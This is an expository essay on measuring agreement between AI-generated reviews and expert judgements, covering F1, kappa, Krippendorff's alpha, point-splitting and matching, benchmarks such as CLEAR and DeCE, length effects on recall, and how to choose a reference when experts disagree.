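For the model and Expert A, $a$ is 2 (points 1 and 2), $b$ is 3 (points 5, 8 and 9) and $c$ is 2 (points 3 and 4). Precision is $a/(a+b)$ and recall is $a/(a+c)$. Substituting these into the formula for F1 gives:

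$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c} = \frac{4}{4 + 3 + 2} \approx 0.44$$

The two lists contain nine entries in total, and four of them belong to a matching pair.

Statisticians call this quantity *positive specific agreement*. It measures how well two judges agree on the things that at least one of them picked out, and it ignores everything that neither did. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, note that it is also named after Dice and Sørensen, and relate it to the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of shared points by the number of distinct points across both lists. For the model and Expert A, that is 2/7, or 0.29. Either number can be calculated from the other, since $J = F_1/(2 - F_1)$. A Jaccard score of 0.29 and an F1 of 0.44 describe the same amount of agreement, so readers need to know which one a study reports.

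Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*, showed that this identity also holds for groups. If several experts do the same task and one calculates F1 for every pair, the average equals the experts' average positive specific agreement. They also showed how F1 is related to kappa, the usual measure of agreement corrected for chance. In terms of the four counts, kappa is:

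$$\kappa = \frac{2(ad - bc)}{(a+b)(b+d) + (a+c)(c+d)}$$

Unlike F1, kappa depends on $d$, the number of points that neither judge made. These are the results for the model and Expert A with different values of $d$:

| Points that neither made ($d$) | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Kappa gets closer and closer to F1 as $d$ grows. When $d$ is very large, the terms that don't contain it hardly matter, which leaves:

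$$\kappa \approx \frac{2ad}{(a+b)d + (a+c)d} = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c} = F_1$$

This happens because chance matches become rare as the number of possible points grows. If there were only 17 possible points ($d = 10$) and the model picked five at random while Expert A picked four, they would share 1.2 on average, so two matches would be only slightly better than chance. With 1,007 possible points, they would share about 0.02 on average, so there is almost no chance agreement to correct for.

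Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, showed the same thing with a larger dataset, where $a$ was 227, $b$ was 31 and $c$ was 50. F1 was 0.849. Kappa was 0.675 when $d$ was 192, but it approached 0.849 as Evans raised $d$ to almost 40,000.

### Nobody can count the points that nobody made

For a proposal review, $d$ would be the number of points that a reviewer could have made but that neither the model nor the expert did. For example, a reviewer could have said that the budget leaves out travel, the title is too long, the team should include a historian, or the study should take place in Portugal. The list has no natural end, and it's also unclear what counts as a single point, since "the budget is unrealistic" could be one point or a separate complaint about every line.

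Hripcsak and Rothschild considered two similar tasks, searching the internet and marking phrases in a text. When two people search the internet, nobody knows how many documents both ignored. A text is finite, but Evans explains that the number of possible phrases in it is still unknown because people divide a text differently. The manual for GATE, a software toolkit for processing text, also warns that kappa does not apply to marking names in a document.

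F1 is therefore usable where kappa is not, because it depends only on $a$, $b$ and $c$, which anyone can count from the two lists. The number of possible points is presumably large, so kappa would probably be close to F1 if one could calculate it.

An evaluator could make $d$ countable by writing a checklist of, say, 30 possible weaknesses and asking the model and the expert to tick those that apply. But this replaces the open-ended task with a series of yes-or-no questions, and kappa then depends on which weaknesses the evaluator lists. Adding 90 far-fetched weaknesses that nobody would tick raises kappa without changing how well the judges agree.

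Sleep spindles are an intermediate case. The recordings contain 256 samples per second, and Christensen and colleagues calculated both F1 and kappa by comparing the experts' marks on each sample. This gives $d$ a value, but the unit counted is a sample rather than a spindle.

### Correcting for chance in free text

Real reviewers don't pick points at random from a large pool, although the argument that chance hardly matters assumes they do. Some criticisms, such as "the sample may be too small" and "the methods need more detail", apply to many proposals. A model could write the same five criticisms every time, without reading the proposals, and still match some of the experts' points. F1 would count these matches as agreement.

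A more general statistic, *Krippendorff's alpha*, offers a way to correct for this without knowing $d$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between two judges' answers about the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance expected by chance. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan, Alonso and Lease, 2022) explains how to estimate $D_e$ by comparing answers about *different* items. For example, comparing translations of two unrelated sentences shows roughly how similar two translations would be by chance.

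For proposal reviews, the distance could be 1 minus F1. Suppose the model's and an expert's reviews of the same proposal have an average F1 of 0.44, a distance of 0.56. When the model's review of each proposal is compared with the expert's reviews of other proposals, the average F1 is 0.20, a distance of 0.80. Alpha is then $1 - 0.56/0.80 = 0.30$. A model that gave every proposal the same five criticisms would have an alpha of about 0, because its reviews would match the expert's reviews of other proposals about as well as those of the same proposal.

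Braylan and colleagues also describe a general distance between two sets of objects. They average the distance from each object in one set to the closest object in the other, repeat this in the other direction, and average the two results. If two objects can only match fully or not at all, this distance equals 1 minus the arithmetic mean of precision and recall. It also works with partial matches.

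Alpha's main drawback is that it is hard to interpret. Braylan and colleagues found that the acceptable value varies greatly with the task and the choice of distance. They proposed two alternatives, one of which estimates the minimum share of distances that are significantly smaller than chance would produce. They tested the measures on seven kinds of task, including translations and ranked lists but not lists of criticisms. Still, comparing reviews of different proposals requires no new data from the experts, and even the raw comparison (0.44 against 0.20 in the example) shows whether a model's agreement with experts depends much on the proposal.

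### When the answers come from a fixed list

If judges choose from fixed labels, such as "fund" and "reject", $d$ is the number of items to which both gave the other label. Vanbelle and colleagues use a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians, A and C, classify 20 recordings of babies' heart rates. Both call six recordings abnormal and 11 normal, and only C calls the remaining three abnormal. With C as the reference, A has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.67 for "abnormal", so F1 is 0.80. For "normal", F1 is 0.88. Cohen's kappa is 0.69, lower than either F1 score, because it discounts the agreement expected by chance, which here is about half the recordings.

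As the example shows, precision, recall and F1 have a separate value for each label. *Evaluating human versus machine learning performance in classifying research abstracts* (2020), which sorted abstracts into evaluation panels, calculated them for each panel and then took the average. Looking at only one label can be very misleading if that label is common. Suppose an expert rejects 94 out of 100 proposals, and we compare her decisions with those of a second expert and of a model that rejects everything. The last row shows two experts at a different funder, where half of the proposals are good enough to fund:

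| Comparison | Both reject | Only one rejects | Both fund | F1, "reject" | F1, "fund" | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and second expert | 90 | 8 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Expert and model that rejects everything | 94 | 6 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Two experts at the other funder | 46 | 8 | 46 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The model agrees with the expert better than her colleague does when agreement is measured by F1 for "reject". Its kappa is 0, which is a fairer description of a model that has not assessed anything. F1 for "fund" also shows the problem, so an evaluator who uses F1 should report it for the rarer label as well.

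Kappa has a limitation too, since a value from a funder that rejects nearly everything isn't comparable with one from a funder that accepts half. The pairs of experts in the first and last rows both agree on 92% of the proposals, but kappa is 0.29 for the first pair and 0.84 for the last. The lower figure is defensible, because the first pair agreed on only two proposals to fund.

All of these measures depend on how common each label is. In the FDA's example with 220 patients, quadrupling the number of patients without the condition lowers the positive percent agreement from 90.9% to 76.8% and raises the overall agreement from 95.9% to 97.5%, even though neither test has changed. It is therefore best to compare two models, or a model and a person, on the same set of proposals.

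For fixed labels, kappa is usually the better summary when one label is much more common than the others, and F1 for each label can be reported alongside it to show which labels the judges disagree on. If the labels are ordered, such as scores from 1 to 7, *weighted kappa* gives partial credit for scores that are close. A common version weights each disagreement by the square of the difference, so 1 against 7 counts 36 times as much as 6 against 7. Krippendorff's alpha is more convenient with more than two judges, or when some judges have not rated every item.

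Vanbelle and colleagues compare three definitions of "chance", in which each judge tosses a fair coin, a coin weighted to match that judge's own habits, or a coin weighted to match both judges' average. For the two obstetricians, the resulting values are 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, so the choice of definition hardly matters there, though it matters more when one judge is much stricter than the other.

### Do these measures assume that a right answer exists?

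Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, argue against using F1 for subjective ratings. Three communication experts rated 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another tried to offer support. The experts answered 21 questions, such as how far the supporter had validated the other person's emotions. They often disagreed, for reasons that the researchers considered legitimate. Kumar and colleagues conclude that expert ratings should not be treated as ground truth and used to score models with "classification metrics" such as F1. They prefer to measure how reliably the model agrees with experts, mainly with weighted kappa, and to compare the result with how reliably the experts agree with each other.

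One possible reply is that the problem is how people interpret F1, not F1 itself. F1 can be calculated without assuming that either judge is correct. It gives the same number whichever judge is the reference, and Hripcsak and Rothschild recommended it for measuring how well experts agree. Kumar and colleagues calculate kappa between the model and the median of the three experts' ratings, which is the same reference they use for F1, so using kappa doesn't avoid treating one set of ratings as special.

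According to the reply, an F1 score looks bad mainly because nobody reports what an expert would get. This is a persuasive answer to one of the study's criticisms, that F1 depends on the number of possible ratings. On a scale of 0 to 100, the experts' average F1 was 63.9 for questions with three possible ratings and 32.0 for questions with seven. A model's score of 30 on the seven-point questions would seem terrible on its own, but nearly as good as an expert's when compared with the 32.0. (The expert figure may be slightly high, because the study's charts compare an expert with a median that includes that expert's own ratings.) Kappa needs an expert baseline too. Kumar and colleagues say the usual labels for its values, such as "moderate" and "substantial", are arbitrary, and use the experts' median kappa of 0.58 as their benchmark instead.

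F1 also treats a rating of 6 as a complete failure if the expert gave 7, just as if the model had given 1. Two models could therefore have the same F1 even if one is always close to the expert's rating and the other is often far from it, and comparing both with an expert's F1 would not reveal the difference. The results suggest that this matters in practice. The experts agreed far less on the seven-point questions than on the three-point ones when measured by F1, but more when measured by weighted kappa, which averaged 0.60 on the seven-point questions and 0.46 on the three-point ones. Part of this reversal may be because weighted kappa tends to be higher on longer scales.

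An expert baseline doesn't fix the problem of common labels either. In the funding example, the model that rejected everything got a higher F1 for "reject" than the second expert did, so the baseline would make the model look better than an expert.

Kumar and colleagues also object to turning a rating scale into two categories to calculate a single F1. When they compared one expert's ratings with those of non-experts on how accepted a person would feel, F1 was 16.4 with all seven ratings. After they split the scale into "high" and "low", F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending on where they split it. Researchers can avoid choosing a flattering split by fixing it in advance and using it for both experts and models, but the score still depends heavily on an arbitrary choice.

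Kumar and colleagues are right to prefer weighted kappa to F1 for ratings, because F1 discards information about ordered scales and can reward a judge for always choosing the common label, not because F1 presupposes a true answer. Most of their criticisms don't apply to lists of points, which have no scale to split and no common label to guess. Near misses also occur in lists, however, because an evaluator has to decide whether "the sample is too small" matches "the study lacks statistical power", and F1 depends on that decision.

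## How is free text turned into points that can be counted?

To compare two prose reviews, an evaluator usually splits each one into points, decides which points match, decides how to handle a point that matches several others, optionally gives serious points extra weight, and then counts. The choices made at each step before the counting can change the score.

### Splitting answers into points

Researchers now often use a language model to split text into separate points. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written reviews of research papers with human ones. The researchers told their model to put exactly one point in each item, make each item understandable on its own, and merge sentences that repeat a point. The model also skips greetings and passages that only summarise the paper.

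Such rules still allow different results. Suppose a model's review of a proposal makes four points and also contains the sentence "The budget is unrealistic, because it leaves out travel and underestimates salaries". The expert made two of those four points and said nothing about the budget. The model's precision is 2/5, or 0.40, if the budget sentence counts as one point, and 2/7, or 0.29, if it counts as three.

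Very small pieces can also lose their meaning. *TriQua* (2026) notes that extracting strictly atomic facts often removes essential context. Shortening "The control group is too small for a subgroup analysis" to "The control group is too small" turns a narrow criticism into a sweeping one.

Fernandes, Dobins and colleagues (2024) show in *PublicHearingBR* how large splitting errors can be. They used GPT-4o to list the opinions reported in 206 news articles about hearings in Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, then checked the list against the articles and cut it from 3,054 opinions to 2,203. In many cases, GPT-4o had counted a claim and the quotation illustrating it as two opinions. The uncorrected list was 39% too long, which would have distorted any recall calculated from it.

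Researchers can test the splitting step on its own. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) had two annotators rate how faithful the extracted claims were to the original text and count the missing claims. Their faithfulness ratings correlated at 0.74 and their missing-claim counts at 0.58, so even people agreed only moderately on how much had been left out.

### Deciding what counts as the same point

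Suppose an expert makes four points about a proposal, a model makes five, and two pairs clearly match. In the only doubtful pair, the expert wrote "the sample is too small" and the model wrote "the study lacks statistical power". A loose rule might match any two points that raise the same worry, here that the study could miss a real effect, which would bring the total to three matches. A strict rule might match them only if the same change to the proposal would fix both. Recruiting more people would answer the expert's criticism, but more precise measurements might be enough to answer the model's, so the total under the strict rule would stay at two.

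| Rule | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Strict | 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

One borderline pair changes F1 as much as switching from Expert B to Expert A did in the earlier example. Either rule is defensible, but a score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which rule was used. Fichtl and colleagues chose a fairly strict one. Two points match only if they concern the same specific issue, so it isn't enough that both mention "experiments". The model leaves out doubtful pairs.

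They also tried two matching methods that need less computation. One counts shared words, and the other matches sentences with similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. Average recall was 0.37 with the language model, 0.36 with embeddings and 0.13 with shared words. Counting words evidently misses most matches. Embeddings seem to do as well as the language model, but the two methods' agreement on which pairs matched was only 0.39. An average can therefore look robust even when many individual matches are doubtful, which matters to anyone who wants to know what kinds of points a model misses.

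### Broad points and serious points

A vague point can match several specific ones. Suppose an expert makes four points about a study: it has no control group, uses a single dataset, reports no margins of error and is unclearly written. A model's only point is that the evaluation is weak, which matches the expert's first three. The model's recall is 0.75 if one point may match many, but 0.25 if each point may match only one other.

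Fichtl and colleagues let one model point match several human points, since a model may reasonably combine two points that human reviewers made separately. This worked badly for praise. In one case, a single broad compliment from the model Llama 4 Scout matched six strengths that human reviewers had listed. They found the effect much smaller for weaknesses, so they based their main results on those. A one-to-one rule would prevent a broad point from earning several matches, but it would also penalise models that combine points sensibly.

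Plain counting also treats a fatal flaw and a typing error as equals. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) and *Beyond Precision* (2026) both propose taking importance into account when checking facts, and the same idea works for expert judgements:

$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\text{total weight of the expert's points that the model made}}{\text{total weight of all the expert's points}}$$

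Suppose an expert lists one fatal flaw, with a weight of 3, and three minor ones, with a weight of 1 each. A model that finds only the fatal flaw has an ordinary recall of 0.25, and one that finds only the minor flaws has 0.75. Both have a weighted recall of 0.50.

Someone still has to choose how much weight each point gets. Fichtl and colleagues had a language model label each weakness as essential, recommended or minor from the text of the review, without giving it the paper, so the label may partly reflect how forcefully the reviewer wrote. Another option is to weight each point by how many experts made it, but that depends on how the experts' points are combined.

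### CLEAR: a checklist written with experts

Fixing the list of topics in advance avoids much of the trouble with splitting. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called CLEAR. The benchmark contains 1,050 samples from nine fields, covering 11 tasks such as summarising court cases and writing clinical notes. For each task, experts designed or validated a rubric, which is a checklist of what an answer should contain. The rubric for court cases has 26 items, including the remedy the plaintiff sought, and took experts over ten hours to create.

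CLEAR has three steps:

1. A language model goes through an expert's answer and copies out what it contains on each checklist item, or writes "N/A" if it contains nothing.
2. A language model does the same with the answer under evaluation.
3. An *LLM judge*, a language model that rates or compares outputs in place of a person, compares the two entries for each item in both directions.

An item counts towards precision if the expert's entry contains everything in the model's, and towards recall if the model's entry contains everything in the expert's. If the expert wrote that the plaintiff sought an injunction and damages, and the model mentioned only the injunction, the item counts towards precision but not recall. Dividing each total by the number of checklist items gives the precision and recall scores.

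CLEAR's scoring differs from counting points because its denominator is the length of the checklist, so anything the model writes outside the checklist has no effect on its score. CLEAR therefore neither penalises padding nor credits good observations that the rubric's designers did not think of.

Each item also gets full credit or none. Ruan and colleagues tell the judge that the task "really comes down to just soft matching", and in one worked example they accept an answer that leaves out the name of a prison. But in another they reject a list that includes 15 of the 17 dates on which a court issued decrees.

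The evidence that CLEAR works is stronger for the copying than for the judging. A human annotator checked entries from 30 extra samples in two tasks and found that nearly all were faithful to the source in one task and 95% in the other. For the judging, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed closely on four tasks, with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.89. This doesn't measure agreement with experts, and the two models could share the same mistakes. A third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been dropped from a related check because it approved most of what it was given.

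Gemini 2.0 Flash did best of the 11 models that Ruan and colleagues tested, with an average F1 of 26.8 out of 100. The conference version of the study, *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 33.4. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores themselves are less informative than the gap between covering a topic and matching the expert on it. When Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted statements of fact for legal cases, it wrote something on every checklist item but had an F1 of only 7.9. The all-or-nothing rule probably explains part of this, since the experts' statements averaged over 5,000 tokens (word pieces).

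### DeCE: criteria from a reference answer

A rubric for a whole task can't anticipate what matters in a particular case, so DeCE, a method from researchers at Thomson Reuters, creates a new checklist for every question. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Beyond Pointwise Scores* on 224 questions about US law. Legal editors had written the questions, each with a "gold" answer divided into "Required Information", which a good answer must include, and "Helpful Information", which is supporting material such as further cases.

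DeCE calculates precision and recall separately, using a language model for each step. For precision, it splits the answer being graded into elements and checks whether the gold answer supports each one. For recall, it turns the Required Information into criteria and checks whether the graded answer satisfies each one. Citing a case that is helpful but not required can therefore raise precision, but omitting it doesn't lower recall.

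One example concerns the expert statements that a patient must file when suing a doctor in Minnesota. The gold answer supports four of the six elements in the model's answer, so precision is 0.67. The model's answer satisfies three of the gold answer's four criteria, so recall is 0.75. Precision counts matches among the model's elements, while recall counts them among the gold answer's criteria. An F-score that combines the two is a useful summary, but it isn't the positive specific agreement described earlier, which needs a single count of matches.

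Yu and colleagues mainly report F2, which favours recall. They compared DeCE with four legal experts, each with at least ten years' experience, who assessed five models' answers to 20 questions. The correlations with the experts' scores were as follows:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCE | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| GPTScore (an LLM judge with general criteria) | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
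| RAGChecker (splits both answers into claims of equal importance) | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

DeCE's advantage is almost entirely in recall, which suggests that it comes from the criteria drawn from the Required Information. But the experts assessed recall by judging whether answers satisfied criteria, much as DeCE does. The 0.80 is therefore mainly evidence that a language model can apply a checklist much as a lawyer would, and weaker evidence that the checklist contains the right things.

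When experts instead gave each answer a single grade from 0 to 4, DeCE's F2 correlated with their grades at only 0.46, while an LLM judge that also gave a single grade reached 0.59. Only one expert assessed each answer, so nobody knows how closely a second expert would have agreed with the first on either test.

A separate review provides better evidence about the checklists. Experts examined all 979 criteria, changed 117 (about 12%), rejected 7 and added 20. For example, one criterion required an answer to cite one of two named cases, and the experts extended it to any relevant case that established the same principles.

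DeCE also showed a difference between models that a single grade would miss. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had a median recall of about 1 but a median precision of about 0.42. A smaller model that Yu and colleagues had trained on legal texts had the highest median precision, about 0.50, but lower recall.

### Both methods trust a single reference

CLEAR and DeCE both compare the model with one expert answer and treat that answer as right and reasonably complete. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that legal questions often allow several valid arguments, so DeCE's precision may be too low when a model's answer relies on a sound case missing from the gold answer. They suggest accepting equivalent cases, and having a person review unlisted cases that models often cite and add the valid ones to the Helpful Information.

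These fixes should work when an expert can confirm that a case is valid law. They would help less with a proposal review, where another expert's main criticism may not be equivalent to the first expert's or objectively valid. CLEAR has the same problem even with a perfect rubric, because a model that named a different "main weakness" from the expert would fail that item. Ruan and colleagues chose tasks that could have a well-defined rubric, so their benchmark mostly avoids such cases.

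The hearings in Brazil show that a single reference can be misleading. Fernandes and colleagues had ChatGPT summarise the transcripts and compared the opinions it listed with those in the news articles. Average precision was 24.8%, and recall was 44.9%. But when a consultant from the Chamber compared the listed opinions with excerpts from the transcripts, the excerpts supported 88% of them. Most of the unmatched opinions had been voiced at the hearings, but the journalists had left them out.

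*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) describes a method that splits legal answers into points and labels each as correct, irrelevant or missing. The method can be used with or without a reference answer. Without one, a language model decides what is missing, so recall measures agreement with that model's opinion.

### Long reviews get high recall

A model that makes more points has more chances to match one made by an expert. Fichtl and colleagues measured this effect on 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and 31 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. They used the versions the reviewers had read, because authors may since have fixed the problems reviewers pointed out. GPT-5's reviews of the ICLR papers averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for human reviews. Across the study, GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 points and human reviews 11. These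 counts apparently include praise.

For each paper, they pooled the weaknesses listed by the human reviewers and calculated recall, the share of the pool that GPT-5 also found. They then calculated recall for each human reviewer against the pool from the paper's other reviewers. Recall was 0.52 for GPT-5 and 0.27 for humans on ICLR, and 0.33 and 0.14 on *Nature Communications*. This suggests GPT-5 is about twice as good as a human reviewer at finding what other reviewers find, but listing more weaknesses can't lower recall, even if the extra ones are wrong.

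Fichtl and colleagues then equalised the number of points. For each paper, they set $K$ to the average number of weaknesses that one human reviewer had listed. They calculated recall for every possible selection of $K$ weaknesses from the model's review and averaged the results, and they treated human reviews in the same way. If a model lists $N$ weaknesses and $m$ of them match a particular human point, the share of selections that cover the point is:

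$$1 - \binom{N-m}{K} \bigg/ \binom{N}{K}$$

When $m$ is 1, this is $K/N$. Suppose a model lists 20 weaknesses, the human pool contains ten, and the model matches five of those ten with one point each. Its raw recall is 0.50. If $K$ is 8, each matched point appears in 8/20 of the selections, so the equalised recall is 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20.

After this adjustment, GPT-5 was about level with the human reviewers, and the study's two other models also fell within a narrow range. Most of GPT-5's apparent advantage therefore came from the length of its reviews.

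The adjustment may slightly underrate the models, because it is equivalent to choosing $K$ of their points at random. Human reviewers presumably wrote down the weaknesses they considered most important, and a model limited to eight points might also choose better than at random. An evaluator could test this by asking the model for only $K$ points. The raw figure is still useful to an author who wants as many of the likely objections as possible and is willing to read 3,000 words to find them.

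GPT-5 was better at finding serious problems than trivial ones. It covered 46% of the weaknesses labelled essential, 34% of those labelled recommended and 12% of the minor ones. Weighting these categories 3, 2 and 1 would raise its overall recall on these figures only slightly, from 0.33 to 0.36. (An overall recall of 0.33 is hard to reconcile with raw recall of 0.52 on one set of papers and 0.33 on the other, so these percentages may already include some adjustment for length.)

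### Checking the model that does the matching

The wording of an LLM judge's instructions affects what kind of mistakes it makes. Fernandes and colleagues gave GPT-4o three versions of the instructions for checking whether excerpts from a transcript supported an opinion, and compared its answers with the consultant's. With the simplest version, GPT-4o caught 67% of the unsupported opinions and wrongly flagged 5% of the supported ones. With the strictest, it caught 91% and wrongly flagged 22%. Deciding whether two points match is a similar judgement about meaning, so stricter or looser instructions could easily change a model's recall.

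False matches also favour long reviews. Suppose a judge wrongly matches 1% of the pairs that don't match, and its mistakes are independent. An expert's point that the model never made has a 10% chance of a false match if the model lists 10 points, and a 26% chance if it lists 30. The longer review gets higher recall even if none of its extra points is relevant.

The best check is to have people match a sample of pairs and compare their decisions with the judge's. Most pairs don't match, so a judge that never reported a match would still agree with people on nearly all of them, like the model that rejected every proposal. Precision and recall for the matches, or kappa, would reveal this failure. At least two people should match the same pairs, because people also disagree about borderline cases and the judge can't be expected to agree with them more than they agree with each other.

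*NitiBench* (2025), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, includes a check of this kind. It compared an LLM judge's scores with those of human experts and adjusted the judge's instructions until F1 exceeded 0.8. The final figure should come from pairs not used in the adjustment, because the instructions may suit only the examples they were adjusted on. Fichtl and colleagues only inspected the results for unusual papers and refined their instructions until the results agreed with their own judgement, so the error rate of their matching is unknown. Using the same matching procedure for human and AI reviews makes the comparison between them more reliable than either recall figure alone, provided the procedure is equally accurate on both.

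## Whose judgement should the model be scored against when experts differ?

Even when an evaluator can match points reliably, the model's score depends on which expert it is compared with. In the invented example, its F1 is 0.67 against Expert B and 0.44 against Expert A. The evaluator could pick one expert, merge the three lists into a single reference, or score the model against each expert in turn. The right choice depends on why the experts differ and what the score is for.

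### Why experts differ

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, sort disagreements between people who label data into noise and signal. Noise comes from inattention, mistakes and unclear instructions, and it hides what people actually think. Signal comes from tasks for which people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. For proposal reviews, it helps to separate five causes:

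| Cause | Example | Likely reply when the expert sees a colleague's points |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | An expert complains about a table that the proposal does not contain. | "I misremembered." |
| Ambiguous instructions | One expert lists every weakness, another only reasons to reject. | "I thought you only wanted the serious ones." |
| Incomplete search | An expert doesn't notice that the budget leaves out travel. | "I missed that, and I agree." |
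| Different criteria | One expert expects a pilot study to have a control group, another doesn't. | "I saw that, but it's fine for a pilot." |
| Different values | One expert prefers risky research, another prefers projects that will probably work. | "I understand, but I would still fund it." |

Only differences in criteria and values are disagreements about the proposal itself. Incomplete search, where an expert doesn't think of a relevant point, is mainly a problem in open-ended tasks. An expert who picks "reject" from a set of options has turned down "fund", but one who leaves a point out of a review may not have thought of it. Many differences between the points experts raise are therefore probably not disagreements.

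An evaluator can measure how consistent each expert is by asking them to judge the same proposals again some weeks later. Suppose two experts give the same verdict on 60% of proposals. If each repeats her earlier verdict 95% of the time, most of their disagreement reflects lasting differences, but if each does so only 65% of the time, much of the disagreement may come from inconsistency. Nenkova and Passonneau's *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* cites a study in which people estimated how much of one text's meaning another text expressed, and agreed with their own earlier estimates in only 82% of cases.

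Having experts repeat their judgements can't show whether a lasting difference between them is legitimate, because an expert who misunderstands a statistical test will probably make the same mistake twice. Discussion is better for this, with the evaluator showing each expert the others' points and asking whether she agrees, disagrees or hadn't noticed them. Leaving out names and collecting the replies in private should make junior experts less likely to defer to senior ones. It's still worth keeping the original lists, since some experts will change their answers just to be polite.

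Kraus and Kroll recommend a small pilot before the main study. For each disagreement in the pilot, the researcher checks whether it came from the task design, the instructions or the annotators' personal judgement. Clearer instructions can fix the first two, but they can also make annotators agree on implausible labels. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting their raters to agree. The raters did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have accepted.

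Kraus and Kroll conclude that how evaluators treat disagreement should depend on the task. Any disagreement about how often a name appears in a document is an error that evaluators should resolve, but they should keep and analyse disagreement about whether language is sexist.

### Four references, four scores

Suppose the experts have discussed the proposal and corrected any slips, and their lists are still the same: points 1, 2, 3 and 4 for Expert A, 1, 2, 5 and 6 for Expert B, and 1, 3, 5 and 7 for Expert C. There are at least four reasonable ways to score the model, which made points 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9:

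| Reference | Points in the reference | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert separately, then averaged | 4 for each expert | 2, 3 and 2 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Points made by at least two experts | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Points made by any expert | 1 to 7 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Points made by all the experts | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

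The same review's recall ranges from 0.43 to 1.00 depending on the rule. An evaluator who chose the rule after seeing the results could make the model look good or bad, so it's important to choose it beforehand.

**Averaging over experts** measures how well the model agrees with an expert picked at random. An applicant would want to know this if she were using the model to prepare for whichever reviewer the funder assigns.

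**Requiring at least two experts** to raise a point before it enters the reference shows whether the model raises concerns that experts share. It removes individual quirks, which suits a funder that wants feedback not to depend on who wrote it. However, the requirement is easier to meet on a larger panel. A point that 30% of all experts would raise has a 22% chance of entering the reference with three experts and an 85% chance with ten. Requiring a fixed share of the panel, such as half, makes studies easier to compare.

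**Accepting any expert's point** makes precision the share of the model's points that at least one expert raised, and recall the share of all the experts' points that the model covers. This recall matters to an author who wants to hear every likely objection. Adding experts can never lower precision, because existing matches remain, and it can create new ones, as it would if a fourth expert raised point 9. But the reference keeps growing as experts are added. When Nenkova and Passonneau divided 100-word news summaries into units of meaning, they found about 34 to 40 different units in four summaries and about 60 in ten. The reference also includes any uncorrected mistake by a single expert.

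**Counting only the points that every expert made** gives a useful recall but a nearly useless precision. Recall shows whether the model missed anything that all the experts thought worth mentioning, which is a sensible minimum requirement. Precision penalises the model for making points 2 and 5, although two of the three experts made each of them. With enough experts, there may be no point that they all made, which leaves recall undefined.

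An evaluator can also calculate precision under one rule and recall under another, much as DeCE does with its required and helpful information. The invented model has a precision of 0.60 against the points that at least one expert made and a recall of 1.00 against the points that every expert made. Both figures are useful for describing the review, but, as with DeCE, a score that combined them would not measure agreement.

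### The case for scoring against one expert at a time

The usual practice with labels such as "fund" and "reject" is to take a majority vote of several people and treat the result as correct. Voting seems to cancel out individual quirks. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, argue that it is usually better to score the model against each person separately and average the scores. Their argument has four steps:

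1. A score should estimate how much good the model's answers will do.
2. If no objective truth exists, people's different answers are all valid, and the same answer from the model can be good for one person and bad for another.
3. The model's value to a group is then the average of its value to each member.
4. The score against one randomly chosen person is therefore an unbiased estimate of the model's value. It may be too high or too low for any one person, but it is right on average. Averaging over several people makes it more precise.

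The second step requires a test for what Resnick and colleagues call *objectivity*, meaning that each item has a ground truth. They add a test for *equanimity*, meaning that a mistake does the same harm however obvious it was. A missed tumour is equally bad for the patient whether it was easy or hard to see, but the hospital may face more legal trouble for missing one that 90% of radiologists would have caught than one that only 60% would have. Equanimity therefore fails for the hospital, even though there is a true answer. Resnick and colleagues recommend averaging over individuals in this case too, because it penalises a mistake more when more people would have avoided it. They present this as a practical choice, since other formulas could also penalise obvious mistakes more.

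| | Every mistake is equally bad | Obvious mistakes are worse |
|---|---|---|
| **A true answer exists** | Score against the truth. If it is unavailable, no method is sure to work. | Score against each person and average. |
| **No true answer exists** | Score against each person and average. | Score against each person and average. |

A majority vote can distort the score because it treats a narrow majority as if it were unanimous. Suppose 60% of experts would fund each of a set of proposals, and a model always answers "fund". It agrees with a randomly chosen expert 60% of the time. Its expected score is 65% against the majority vote of three experts and 68% against that of five. As the panel grows, the score approaches 100%, even though 40% of experts disagree with each answer.

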